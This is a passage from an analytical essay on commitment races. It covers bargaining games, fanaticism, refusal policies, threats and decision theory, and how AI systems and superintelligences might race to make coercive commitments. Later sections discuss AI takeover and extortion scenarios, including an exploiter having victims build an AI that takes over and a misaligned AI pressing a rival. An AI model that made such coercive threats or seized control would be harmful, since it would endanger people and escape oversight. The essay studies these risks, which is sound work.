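| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Payoffs rise as r falls. Two rivals who both have a lot to learn from reflection don't race to commit, and they do better against each other than two rivals who have nothing to learn.

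Equal rivals could also toss a coin to decide which of them commits. With r at 0.9, each would expect 0.46, which is more than they would expect from randomising separately, because they would never both commit. But rivals who could hold each other to the result could presumably also hold each other to waiting, which is worth 0.5 to each.

### When only one side has much to learn

Now suppose Paul has an r of 1, because no amount of reading would change his mind about cattle, and Ruth has an r of 0.6. Each could demand 0.8. Committing alone would be worth only 0.48 to Ruth, so she waits whatever Paul does. Paul can work this out, so he commits without fear of a collision and takes 0.8, leaving Ruth with 0.2.

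This is the only equilibrium, and a larger L doesn't change it. Ruth gets only 0.2 of the pie, though she puts it to its best use. If Paul's r had also been 0.6, both would have waited and got 0.5 each, so Ruth's interest in reflection reduces her share by 0.3 only because Paul doesn't have the same interest.

When both sides could gain from committing, it is less obvious which one will. If Paul's r is 1 and Ruth's is 0.9, there are again two equilibria in which only one side commits and one in which both randomise. The randomised equilibrium is a poor guide to who commits, because each side's probability of committing must keep the other side indifferent. With L = 0, Ruth would commit 60% of the time and Paul only 52%, although Paul has more to gain.

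Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, approach a similar problem with risk dominance, the test of safety that Fischer and colleagues also used. In a game where each player has two choices, the test multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to depart from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one.

If only Paul commits, he would lose 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by waiting, and Ruth would lose 0.2 by committing, so the product is 0.06. If only Ruth commits, the product is 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.044. Risk dominance therefore selects the outcome where Paul commits. The second factor is the same in both products, so as long as breakdown hurts both sides equally, the side with the higher r is always the one that commits.

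Unequal losses from breakdown can reverse this. If Paul would lose an extra 1 from breakdown and Ruth would lose nothing extra, the products become 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for Paul and 0.22 × 1.2 = 0.264 for Ruth, so Ruth leads. An agent with more to learn can still be the one to commit if it would lose much less from breakdown.

Van Damme and Hurkens applied this method to two firms that sell the same product. Each can commit to a quantity early, or wait and respond to the other's. The table shows an example calculated with their formulas. The price is 30 minus total output, and making a unit costs one firm 10 and the other 6. The table lists the high-cost firm's profit first.

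| | Low-cost firm commits | Low-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **High-cost firm commits** | −16, 28 | 32, 64 |
| **High-cost firm waits** | 9, 98 | 28.4, 87.1 |

Committing alone would raise the high-cost firm's profit by only 3.6, against 10.9 for the low-cost firm. If both commit, they produce so much that the price falls to 8, and the high-cost firm sells every unit at a loss. The products are 272 when the low-cost firm leads and 128 when the high-cost firm does, so the low-cost firm leads. Van Damme and Hurkens caution that this shortcut can mislead when players have more than two choices, so they also solved the full game, in which a firm can commit to any quantity. They found that the low-cost firm still leads.

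Ruth's disadvantage also depends on how well Paul can read her. In a hypothetical crowd of strangers, half have nothing to learn from reflection (an r of 1), half are reflective (an r of 0.6), and nobody can tell which kind they have met. The reflective half always wait. If L is 0, the others do better by committing as long as fewer than 60% of their opponents commit, so all of them commit. They average 0.40 and the reflective half average 0.35. If L is 1, that threshold falls to 20%, so the others commit only 40% of the time, and both kinds average 0.44. Reflective agents may therefore lose little or nothing to early committers who can't identify them. But an agent whose code or internal reasoning others can inspect would not have this protection.

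### Fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 post, describes people who resemble the rival with nothing to learn. It defines ideological fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. Because they are certain, they resist further reflection and try to lock in their current values, which advanced AI might let them do permanently.

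The post argues that fanatics have more bargaining power because others find their threats more believable. People would take a threat of world war more seriously from a hate-filled fanatic than from a mild-mannered democratic leader. The post also cites North Korea, which has an economy of only about $30 billion but deters outside intervention partly by credibly threatening enormous damage. It attributes this credibility to a lack of moral restraint, though, not to having finished reflecting. An agent with settled values and strong scruples would therefore have less leverage than a fanatic.

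Fanatics may also have less to fear from breakdown. According to the post, someone who thinks a sacred value has been violated can feel that they have nothing left to lose, and some fanatics welcome war. In the game, this means a negative L. If d is 0.8 and an agent values a fight at more than 0.2, it prefers committing even when certain that its rival has committed too. A rival that knows this and would suffer from a fight should wait and take 0.2.

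That would be a lopsided peace, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism makes war more likely, partly because fanatics overestimate their chances of winning. The post says this of the Islamic State group, which had a budget of perhaps $2 billion when it fought a coalition with American support. Fanatics may also demand something that can't be divided, such as sole control of a holy site, which leaves no share 1 − d for the other side.

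The rival may also doubt that it would get to keep its share. The post suggests that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. In the game, if Ruth thinks she has an even chance of keeping her 0.2, that share is worth 0.1 to her. If she thinks Paul will later take it too, she gains nothing by giving way, and when L is zero she might as well commit too. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

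The post leaves open how these effects add up, and a footnote calls the relation between fanaticism and commitment races unclear. Its evidence about bargaining consists of historical examples rather than a count of how often fanatics got their way. A high r helps an agent commit first but doesn't give it military strength. The post also lists serious weaknesses of fanatical movements, including poor judgement and difficulty forming broad coalitions.

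An agent that feels certain of its values can also be mistaken. It acts on the r it believes it has, but its loss depends on its true r. Suppose Paul feels sure his r is 1 when it is really 0.6. He commits and takes 0.8 of the pie, but by the standards he would reach on reflection, that share is worth 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 he would have had if both had waited. His overconfidence leaves Ruth with 0.3 less and gains him nothing. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo gives the extreme example of a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked.

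It may be impossible to persuade a fanatic that they have made this kind of mistake. The post argues that some fanatics would still endorse their values after learning more, because they want to be more devout rather than better informed. For them r really is 1, so only other people will think anything was wasted.

### Firms that build before they know the demand

Economists have studied a similar choice between commitment and flexibility in business. A firm that builds a large factory early can discourage its rival from expanding, but waiting would let it match its capacity to demand. Uncertainty about demand makes early choices worse on average, as unfinished reflection does in the pie game.

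The basic result comes from *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992), which studies a market with linear demand and costs. A firm that can move first does so only if demand is not too uncertain. When the two firms are alike, both move early if uncertainty is low and late if it is high. When one firm knows much more about demand than the other, the better-informed firm may move first. It has less to learn by waiting, so it is in the same position as the rival with the higher r.

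*Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) gives exact thresholds for two identical firms that can invest early to lower their production costs. We can express uncertainty as a percentage by dividing the standard deviation of demand by the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' initial unit cost. For one cost of capital in the model (η = 0.2), the thresholds are roughly as follows.

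| Uncertainty about demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 27% | Both invest early |
| Between 27% and 34% | One invests early and the other waits |
| Above 34% | Both wait |

In a very narrow band near 27%, either of the first two outcomes is possible.

With no uncertainty, a firm that invested early alone would earn about 2% more than if both had waited, and its follower would earn 7% less. If both invested early, each would earn 4% less. These stakes are much smaller than in the pie game, and following is worse than both investing early, because firms that have both overbuilt still have customers. The contest is then a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken. When uncertainty is low, both firms invest early even though each would earn more if both waited, whereas in the pie game a rival's commitment is always a reason to hold back.

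Dewit and Leahy call commitment "aggressive" when it pays against a rival that waits, and "defensive" when it pays against a rival that commits. Defensive commitment matters more when each firm sees that the other has started to invest before either has decided how much to invest. In the titanium dioxide industry, for example, factories took years to build. Kerr-McGee announced its plans before Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont cut back. In this version of the model, the firms either both invest early or both wait, and they can still both invest early at uncertainty of up to about 40%.

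In the pie game, all commitment is aggressive. An agent would commit defensively only if it preferred a collision, where both sides make incompatible demands, to the share its rival would leave. This could happen if a collision caused a short delay rather than a complete breakdown, so milder collisions may encourage more early commitment than severe ones.

Firms with different costs behave much as Paul and Ruth do. Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, find that the firm with lower costs stays willing to commit at levels of uncertainty that make its rival wait. If the difference in costs is large, the low-cost firm leads in the only equilibrium at intermediate uncertainty. But a cost advantage persists after the bargaining is over, and a low-cost firm is usually a good one to have in charge of production. An agent with a high r may have no advantage other than having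 stopped thinking, which doesn't suggest it would be good to have in charge.

Maggi (1996), in *Endogenous Leadership in a New Market*, finds that under fairly general conditions, even when two firms are identical, one invests early while the other waits to see how profitable the market is. The early firm stays larger if the market turns out close to expectations or worse, but the two end up the same size if it is highly profitable.

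Ruble (2016), in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty*, explains why Maggi finds more commitment than Spencer and Brander do. Spencer and Brander's leader has to buy all its capacity either early or late, but Maggi's can buy some early and add more later. A small early purchase is then worthwhile at almost any level of uncertainty, unless the news might be so bad that nobody would want to produce.

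However, one of Ruble's examples suggests that the benefit can be tiny. In it, the price is 1 minus total output, and a unit of capacity costs 0.5 today and either 0.1 or 0.9 tomorrow, with equal probability. A firm that must buy all its capacity on one of the two days expects a profit of 0.031 from buying today and 0.046 from waiting, so it waits. A firm that can add capacity tomorrow buys 0.05 units today, a fifth of what the first firm would buy if it didn't wait, but this raises its expected profit by less than 0.2% compared with waiting. Partial commitment is worthwhile more often than complete commitment partly because it risks so little, which is also why it may not gain much.

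In the laboratory, people rarely settle into the roles of leader and follower. In *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999), students acted as identical firms that could set their output early or wait. In theory, a leader would produce 12 units and earn 72 while its follower earned 36, and firms choosing simultaneously would earn 64 each. In the main sessions, participants moved early in 61% of cases, but chose 12 units in only 10% of those. The most common early choices were 8 and 10.

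They had good reason to be cautious. The best reply to 12 units is 6, but followers' estimated behavior implies a reply of nearly 9. A leader who produced 12 would then have earned about 38, far less than the 64 available from an even contest. Followers also tended to reward restraint, and restrained choices became more common in later rounds. The experiment is not a close match for Paul and Ruth, who have different reasons to commit, because its students were interchangeable and the choice of leader was arbitrary. Still, it suggests that d may be well below 0.8 among people, which would raise the r that makes commitment worthwhile.

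### Waiting more than once

The rivals in the pie game choose only once, so two agents who both wait are safe. In practice, either could still commit next year. As they reflect, they have less reflection left to skip, so r rises. Two agents with no reason to commit today may therefore both expect to have one later.

This can bring the race forward. Let r be 0.5 today and 0.9 next year, with d = 0.8 and L = 0. If today were the only chance to commit, a lone commitment would be worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 from mutual waiting, so both agents would wait. But if they wait and then play next year's randomised equilibrium, each can expect only 0.34, so committing alone today is better. In today's randomised equilibrium, the prospect of next year's race leads each agent to commit with a probability of about 22%, even though it expects to lose half the value of whatever it wins. The average payoff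 falls to 0.31.

Kokotajlo's argument predicts this kind of premature commitment, but it doesn't always happen. If L is 1, next year's race is worth 0.45 to each of them. That is more than the 0.4 from committing alone today, so both wait, at least for the first year. They would also wait if they could agree in advance on a peaceful way to settle matters next year.

Other omissions change the thresholds in different directions. If an agent that waits has a probability s of keeping its resources, mutual waiting is worth only s/2, and the threshold falls from 1/(2d) to s/(2d). If the demand d and s are both 0.8, an r of 0.5 is enough to make early commitment tempting. An agent that feels insecure may therefore stop reflecting even though it has a lot to learn.

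A lone commitment can fail because the rival never looks at it, or sees it and refuses to yield. With r = 0.9 and d = 0.8, it has to succeed at least 69% of the time to be worth more than an even split, even if the committed side loses nothing beyond the pie when it fails.

The game also fixes d, although a committer can choose how much to demand. If both agents could demand only 0.7, with r at 0.9 and L at 0, each would commit 30% of the time instead of 52%, and the chance of breakdown would fall from 27% to 9%. Each would get 0.44 on average instead of 0.34. But, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, neither agent gains by demanding less when its rival can't see the demand in time.

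Finally, an agent in this game can't bind itself to a share without also fixing its values. If Ruth could sign a contract like Paul's and go on reading, her r would be 1, and she would have as much reason to commit as he does. She would no longer be at a disadvantage, but they would be in the first row of the table for equal rivals, where breakdown is most likely.

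## Would a rational rival give in?

Paul's contract gains him nothing if Ruth would rather go to court than sign. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that she signs whenever signing leaves her better off than a lawsuit would. The ultimatum game is the simplest test of that assumption. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

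A responder who cares only about money should accept a single dollar. Threatening to reject it shouldn't help, because standard game theory rules out threats that a player would have no interest in carrying out, as *Credible Threats* (2025) notes. Yet people do reject low offers, and most researchers think they do so out of fairness. *Ultimatum game* (Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) suggests instead that responders reject an offer if they would regret losing it less than the proposer would regret not having made the best offer. It describes this as a rational way to punish.

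If Paul had known that Ruth would refuse anything under half, he would have had no reason to sign his contract. But a responder who always refuses low offers gets nothing whenever the other side is stubborn or has made a mistake.

### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and decision theory, described a less wasteful policy in *planecrash*, a long work of fiction in which children learn it by dividing sweets. Mikhail Samin explains it in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. Suppose two sides are dividing 10 units and the responder considers 5 fair. If the other side demands some amount x greater than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x. The demander then gets just under 5 on average, however large x is.

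For a demand of 8, the limit is 62.5%. If the responder accepts 62% of the time, the demander expects 8 × 0.62 = 4.96, slightly less than the 5 it would get by asking for half. The table shows how much the responder loses by following the policy.

| Demand | Chance of accepting (just under) | Responder's average | Responder's payoff from always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 4 |
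| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 3 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 1 |

When the demand is 8, the responder loses 0.75 on average by sometimes refusing, whereas it would lose 2 by always refusing. The demander gets 3 less on average than it would from a responder that always accepts.

One of Samin's readers suggested a different rule, under which the responder accepts with a probability equal to the fraction offered. This also makes an even split the best demand, since asking for 5 out of 10 yields 2.5 on average and asking for 6 yields 2.4. But the responder then rejects half of all fair offers. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts as often as possible without rewarding demands for more than half.

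Samin applies the same idea to a version of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight alone gets 5, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and tossing a coin for the right to go straight is worth 2 to each. If one driver has committed to going straight, the other should swerve 97% of the time, so that the committed driver averages 1.85, which is worse than the coin toss. These payoffs imply that a driver who swerves alone loses 1, so the one following the rule averages about −4. The worse the crash, the less often a driver needs to refuse to swerve, but here a driver who refuses only 3% of the time still loses about four times as much against a stubborn rival as one who always swerves.

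### What refusal does to early commitment

In the pie game, an early committer demands a share d and retains a fraction r of its worth. If its rival accepts with a probability just under 1/(2d), the committer's average payoff is just under

(1/(2d)) × rd = r/2.

The agent's payoff no longer depends on how much it demands. Even an agent with nothing to learn from reflection (r = 1) gets slightly less than the half it would have had if both sides had waited. With r at 0.9, it gets 0.45, compared with the 0.72 it would get by demanding 0.8 from a rival that always yields.

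A refuser that knew the committer's r could be more lenient. Against a demand of 0.8, it could accept up to 69% of the time if r is 0.9, and always if r is below 0.625. But a refuser this lenient would not deter someone like the overconfident Paul, who feels sure that his r is 1.

The policy sacrifices little because it makes greed only slightly unprofitable, but this also makes it a weak deterrent. Suppose a committer with an r of 0.9 can't tell which rivals follow Yudkowsky's rule and which always yield. Demanding 0.8 is still worthwhile unless at least 81% follow the rule. If those rivals always refused instead, 31% would be enough to deter the demand. If r is 1, even a few rivals who always yield make the demand worthwhile, unless the others refuse noticeably more often than the rule requires.

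The rule also relies on the demander doing the arithmetic. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that the rule can't induce a rational opponent to offer more than a fixed threshold would, and that it gives irrational optimists an excuse to make a low offer and hope to get lucky. With a fixed threshold, a low offer has no chance of being accepted, but the person who set the threshold loses more when optimists ignore it.

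### Second offers and boulders

Real bargainers can often come back with a better offer, which makes the rule exploitable. Suppose someone demands 9, has a 50% chance of getting it, and falls back on an even split if refused. They average 7. Samin suggests rejecting all opening offers from such people, explaining the policy, and then applying the rule once to their final offer. But one of Samin's readers points out that people sometimes have honest reasons to come back with a new offer, such as finding that their alternative is worse than they expected or learning something about the goods. The reader couldn't find a rule that allowed for this without also rewarding people who only pretended to have such reasons.

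Someone deciding whether to refuse a demand also needs to know what the other side stands to gain. Samin advises refusing if you know nothing about the other side's payoffs. Another reader replied that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car should obviously swerve. Samin agreed about natural boulders, because swerving doesn't cause more of them to fall, but would not swerve for one that somebody had sent down the hill to make drivers swerve. Similarly, people who never give in to threats should still pay the mortgage, because the lender would repossess the house for its own benefit, whether or not doing so frightened other borrowers.

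So the right response depends on why the demand exists, and a demander can try to hide that. A company may give its customer-service staff no authority to negotiate, so that complaining to them can't change the offer. A refuser who recognizes this tactic will treat the staff's offer as the company's own.

Committing to values early makes it easier to hide that they were adopted for leverage. If Paul has felt since childhood that he can only be happy with a ranch that covers 70% of the estate, Ruth can't deter him by refusing. If he cultivated the feeling because he expected her to give in to it, a policy of refusing makes sense because it could have deterred him. By the time they meet, Paul may be equally sincere in either case, and Ruth would have to investigate his past to tell which is true.

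### Carrying out a threat that has failed

A policy of refusal deters people only if they expect the refuser to follow through. But once someone has made a greedy demand, refusing it only makes both sides poorer. A committer that can still back down has the same problem if its rival refuses. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, asked whether a rational person would carry out a commitment in such circumstances.

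Gauthier begins with a promise between two farmers. Both would gain by helping each other with the harvest, but one farmer's crops ripen first. Once those crops are in, that farmer has nothing more to gain from helping the neighbour. If both know this, the neighbour won't help in the first place, and each will harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that people who always do whatever is best from that point on have misunderstood their reasons. In his view, it is rational to keep a commitment if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made one. It is therefore rational for the first farmer to return the help, because exchanging help leaves that farmer better off than harvesting alone.

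Threats normally fail this test. Suppose the farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops contributing. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the first farmer with no usable lane. That is worse than maintaining the lane alone, which the first farmer would have done without the threat. So carrying out the threat isn't rational, and a rational farmer who knows this can't sincerely make it. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence, which depends on such a threat, and here he partly retracts that defence.

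The retraction is only partial because a threat can belong to a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money by retaliating today and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose an agent demands 0.8 in each of ten similar bargains and fights whenever its rival refuses. If it succeeds eight times, it gets 6.4, more than the 5 from even splits, so by Gauthier's test it should carry out the two threats that failed. If it succeeds only six times, it gets 4.8 and would have done better with even splits. The break-even success rate is 62.5%, and Yudkowsky's rule keeps a demander's success rate just below that. Gauthier suspects that threats might be altogether irrational in a world of fully rational people, because their best response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance.

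Gauthier also rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the agent more if they failed than everything the policy could gain. A demand backed by the threat of all-out war would usually be one. He admits that an agent following this rule may be unable to make the one threat that would have saved it.

Derek Parfit had already argued for a different view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave becomes someone who always ignores threats and can't hide the change, so the threats become pointless and the slavery ends. Later, the master forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the master kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores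 threats but irrational to ignore this one.

Gauthier names Parfit as a possible source of the objection he is answering. He replies that a theory of rationality defeats itself if it tells people to make themselves irrational, and that we should prefer a theory that doesn't. That is a reason to want Gauthier's theory to be true, but it may not persuade someone facing the bomb to keep the coconut. The disagreement continues over functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's attempt to explain in general why agents should act on the policies they would want others to predict. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which Wolfgang Schwarz first wrote as a referee report on a paper for a philosophy journal, explains why philosophers have been slow to accept the theory and why Schwarz thinks it is wrong.

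An agent that can rewrite its own code could avoid Parfit's difficulty by removing its own choice in advance. It would only have to decide whether binding itself was worthwhile, and Parfit and Gauthier mostly agree on that question. But a committer could do the same, and then neither side could back down.

### Is refusing an unfair offer also a threat?

*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* points out that a responder who says "offer me at least $5 or we both get nothing" resembles someone making a threat, because it proposes to hurt itself to change what someone else does. If sensible agents never give in to threats, the proposer should ignore the demand and offer $1.

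Several readers replied that it depends on what is fair. They thought it legitimate to refuse less than a fair share, but extortion to refuse less than $9. One of them argued, however, that the numbers in the game don't determine which share is fair. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing apples, and Alice suggests an even split. Bob might say he should get more because he is hungrier, or because each apple gives him two units of utility and gives her only one. But he could make the second claim true by changing the scale he uses to measure his own utility. They need a standard from outside the game, such as custom, and they may choose different ones.

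### Would capable agents race at all?

Yudkowsky argued in reply to *The Commitment Races problem* that races happen only among agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If somebody insisted on $6 out of $10, he would agree slightly less than five times in six, and committing earlier wouldn't change that. He finds it especially suspicious that the usual reasoning lets the agent that thinks less get $9.

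Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle this well, which is why he had restricted his argument to consequentialists in the narrow sense. But when asked for a theory of rationality, experts usually offer one that is consequentialist in this sense, and developers might build it into an AI. Or an AI might adopt the theory early because it works well when no other agents are around, then get caught in a race to commit before it has learned better.

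Kokotajlo later became more hopeful. Anyone who understands commitment races has a reason to stop being a narrow consequentialist, and few agents start out as one, because evolution and culture have given them defences against exploitation. An AI could have an explicit defence, such as checking whether each plan would let someone exploit it. If enough agents have such defences, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and the others may gang up on it. This holds only if would-be bullies expect the defences and the defences can distinguish extortion from an honest request. Kokotajlo still considers the problem one of his top priorities.

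*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) challenges the idea that fair demands and proportionate refusals solve the whole problem. DiGiovanni argues that they would do so only if nearly all capable agents adopted this policy, or if the other side chose its own policy as a best response to yours. The second condition is hard to count on, because you have refused to adapt to the other side, and it may have refused to adapt to you for the same reason.

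Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still reason differently about a bargain because they start with different beliefs about whom they will meet. They may also have learned to bargain with different opponents. In a race, they choose before they have common knowledge of each other, so Yudkowsky can't rely on what two perfectly rational agents would do if each fully understood the other.

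Yudkowsky's policy is to punish people who demand more than he considers fair. In Martín Soto's version of the objection, a rival could likewise punish Yudkowsky for having that idea of fairness, which would give him a reason to adopt the rival's.

For example, A thinks an even split of 10 is fair, while B thinks B deserves 7. Each is equally likely to make the offer, always offers the split it considers fair, and follows Yudkowsky's rule if the other asks for more. When A offers an even split, B accepts 60% of the time, because B thinks A deserves only 3 of the 5 A is taking. When B demands 7, A accepts 71% of the time. The table shows their average payoffs, with A's first, both in this case and if either adopts the other's standard.

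| | B adopts A's standard | B keeps its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own standard** | 5, 5 | 2.6, 4 |
| **A adopts B's standard** | 4, 6 | 3, 7 |

This is Chicken again, with standards of fairness in place of demands. A and B each do better by adopting the other's standard if the other won't change it. If neither changes, they lose about a third of the pie, which is much better than a complete breakdown, so probabilistic refusal helps even when it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

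Risk dominance also favours the even split, because B loses 1 by insisting on its own standard against a firm A, while A loses only about 0.4 by insisting against a firm B. DiGiovanni likewise expects fair demands to be more common than greedy ones, since more agents will accept them, but doubts that this is enough to rule out disaster.

Yudkowsky answered Soto that sufficiently smart agents won't reward an opponent for trying to reason one level above them. If he met someone who insisted on playing that way, he would refuse anything less than $9, and no amount of extra sophistication would help them. Soto replied that Yudkowsky would also lose the dollar he could have had. An AI has a reason to be stubborn if it believes most others are predicting it and will adapt to it, and Soto saw no argument that such beliefs would be rare among superintelligences.

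Soto and DiGiovanni conclude only that damaging conflicts are possible, so they need to assume only that some capable agents begin with beliefs that make stubbornness look worthwhile. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and thinks that those willing to risk it would probably need to have extreme values and little to lose. Yudkowsky's conclusion is much stronger, so he has to assume that capable agents will converge on similar policies, or will at least adapt to his.

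Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for agents with different standards of fairness to compromise. Each starts with the division it considers fair, then offers fallbacks that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, the first fallback might be worth 98 to the agent offering it and 99 to the other, and the second 96 and 98. The two series of offers eventually meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than fighting, and neither side gains by adopting a greedier standard.

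DiGiovanni objects that some agents wouldn't agree to the procedure. Suppose a misaligned AI called Clippy is confident that an AI called Friendly will back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a war, so it may ask for more. Clippy therefore stays out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is harder than proving what it will do.

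### AIs that learn from people

Wei Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. The solution might just be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

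Dai also thinks people handle threats badly. Many obey empty threats of hell, film heroes regularly give in to villains, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from humans how to respond to threats, or defer to humans about it, may be no better. They may even do worse, because future threats could be very different from those human instincts evolved to handle.

Kokotajlo replied that society mostly works despite this. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He thinks AIs only as competent as humans would most likely squabble for a while and then set up a stable government. Dai answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, because they need their labour and fear a rebellion. But an exploiter with a superintelligence could demand that its victims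 build an AI loyal to the exploiter and let that AI take over.

Dai's conclusion depends on AIs inheriting human habits, and Kokotajlo partly accepts it. He thinks that if AI leads to a terrible conflict, the most likely causes include AIs that deferred to humans and AIs that someone built as naive consequentialists. The comparison with kidnapping also depends on a government strong enough to stop the kidnappers, and two superintelligences meeting for the first time might not have one.

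### Could superintelligences easily solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it reads its rival's commitment, but it can decide when to start reading. Two careful agents could therefore think for as long as they liked without looking at each other, then commit to demands that were likely to be compatible.

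If the demands overlap a little, a rule that limits punishment keeps the damage small. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment increases the other side's shortfall and so triggers more punishment, but the steps get smaller and both end up with 47%.

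The second part of the punishment is meant to deter gamblers. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a rival who gives in, and still keep 49% after meeting a firm one who had demanded 51%. If both sides use the full rule, the gambler ends up with 28% and the firm rival with 9%.

The same rule is much harsher when the demands are far from compatible. If both sides demand the same share, each gets half minus three percentage points for every point it demanded above half. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, each gets nothing. The essay's answer is that superintelligent beings would understand each other's biases well enough to make nearly compatible demands. But Soto and DiGiovanni doubt this, and the essay gives no independent reason to believe it.

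On 13 April 2025, its author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately before it had finished committing. Three days later they reported a potentially fatal flaw. A firm agent could make an exception and yield to any rival that had bound itself before realising that anyone would make this exception. This avoids a fight with such rivals and can't encourage them, because by definition they didn't know about the exception when they committed. But if careful agents all reason this way, the winner may once again be whoever committed without thinking.

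Another participant argued that refusal should target the decision to become unyielding. If many agents bound themselves and then concealed why, others would learn to suspect and refuse every unyielding rival. The author thought this might be right but was no longer certain that races end fairly. The revised claim in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, that limited punishment might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster, is useful but much weaker than the claim in the title.

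Even if superintelligences could solve the problem, the agents that face it first may be less capable. A reader asked DiGiovanni why people shouldn't leave the problem to AIs, which will be better at decision theory. DiGiovanni answered that skill at other problems doesn't guarantee skill at this one, and that early AIs may have to make commitments before they have thought much about it. The people who build them could also lock in a bad decision on their behalf.

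## Can an agent gain leverage while it goes on reflecting?

Ruth could have signed a contract like Paul's and gone on reading, which would have fixed her demand while leaving her values open. But her year of reading might also have taught her something about the bargain itself, such as that Paul had signed first, and she couldn't then have changed her demand in response. If she had left her demand open too, Paul might have taken advantage of that.

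### The price of responding to what you learn

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this conflict has no solution that works for every set of starting beliefs. An agent that lets new information change its actions will do better in some situations, but in others its rivals will exploit it. Which effect matters more depends on what the agent believes before it learns anything.

The argument starts from a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000 only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a binding promise to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because paying was part of the best plan given its starting beliefs.

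The bet could also depend on a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that expects to face this bet has a reason not to work out the digit, because knowing it might stop the agent from paying. But the digit might be useful for something else. If its only other use were to answer a quiz show question, the agent could plan to compute it for the show and forget it afterwards. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee every use of what it might learn.

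Commitment races create the same conflict. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight only if the other swerves never crashes, but a rival who knows this policy will go straight and force the driver to swerve. Drivers who commit early to going straight to avoid this will crash if both start out believing that most people give way.

Soto points out that if an agent learned everything and then chose which information to use, its choice would depend on everything it had learned, so a rival could still exploit that dependence. If the choice didn't depend on anything the agent had learned, the agent would just be following a fixed plan.

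Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they react to news in the way their past selves would have wanted. They never need to stay ignorant unless somebody punishes them for knowing something, and the punisher would lose by it. Soto agreed, and admitted to having caricatured updateless agents as scared of learning. But the past self still has to decide, while knowing little, which news the agent should react to. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently, so their policies may clash.

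Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve this. As a Go player improves, it becomes easier for them to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of themselves. Likewise, smarter agents will get better at coordinating, but also at tricking each other out of a slightly larger share. Soto accepts that the comparison doesn't settle which skill would grow faster, and even thinks that almost all deliberation is probably safe in practice, based more on how real agents think than on any theorem.

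One of Soto's readers suggested that agents should stick to their original plan whatever they observe, but let their own reasoning change it. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that other agents might not do the same, and could still gain by committing before they had thought.

Ruth may find it more useful to separate what she learns about her values from what she learns about Paul. Most of what she reads about forests and hospitals gives her no information about what Paul will do, so she can let it change her values without letting it change her demand. Her values and her demand aren't completely separate, though. If she learns that a small forest would do nearly as much good as a large one, she has less reason to fight for her share, and Paul might start sending her books to persuade her of this. But Soto's problem mainly concerns information about rivals,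 which is a small part of what someone learns by reflecting on their values.

### Noticing a possibility you had overlooked
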